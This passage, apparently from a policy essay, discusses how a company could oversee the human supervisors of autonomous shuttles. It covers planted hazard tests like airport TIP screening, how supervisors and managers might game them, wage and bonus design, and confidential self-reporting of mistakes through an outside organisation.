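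Planted tests would give each supervisor more practice noticing hazards and a score that does not depend on luck. If tests made up 2% of situations, each supervisor would face about 40 a month. Airport use of TIP shows that this is practical, and the rare-target experiments suggest that bursts of more frequent targets with feedback improve detection. Control rooms pose a difficulty that airports do not, because when a supervisor presses the stop button during a test, the software cannot safely assume that the fake hazard was the only reason. The shuttle should therefore always stop, and the company should run tests only where a sudden stop would be harmless, such as at low speed with nobody behind.

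This restriction could give the tests away, because supervisors would notice that none occur in heavy traffic. The company could partly make up for this by replaying heavy-traffic scenes during training shifts. Supervisors may also warn each other about a test they have just seen, so colleagues on the same shift should get different ones. Managers could also cheat by planting easy tests before an inspection and showing the regulator the scores.

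Supervisors would earn a steady hourly wage that did not depend on how often they intervened. The wage should be high enough to attract and keep experienced people. The trucking studies support this, though more strongly as a way to recruit safer staff than to change anyone's behaviour. A company could still undermine this arrangement by giving the best shifts to people who rarely stop a shuttle, so someone outside the control room should check whether rosters and promotions depend on intervention counts.

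It is harder to say whether test scores should affect pay. In the theory of planted tests, a bonus for catching them makes careful watching worthwhile. But a bonus also rewards supervisors for learning to recognise the fakes, and the public records on TIP do not show which effect is stronger. The company could sensibly start by using scores only to decide who needs training. It could later offer a modest bonus to half the supervisors, chosen at random, and compare how many real hazards the two groups miss in the reviewed clips.

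Finally, supervisors could report their own mistakes, near misses and tiredness without punishment. As in aviation, the protection would require reporting by a deadline and would exclude deliberate violations, intoxication and crashes. It could not bind a prosecutor, and the company should tell its supervisors so. Some people would report a mistake only because they expected a reviewer to find it, but the company would lose little by protecting them, since it would still get their explanation. It could also require retraining, provided this was not a disguised punishment, as it was at JR West.

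An outside organisation should receive the reports and remove the names. If only 30 people work in the room, a manager who reads that a shuttle nearly hit a cyclist on Tuesday night can still look up who was on shift. The outside organisation could leave out dates and places, or wait until it had several similar reports and pass them on together. Urgent hazards can't wait that long, so a supervisor who reports one would have to rely on the company's promise.
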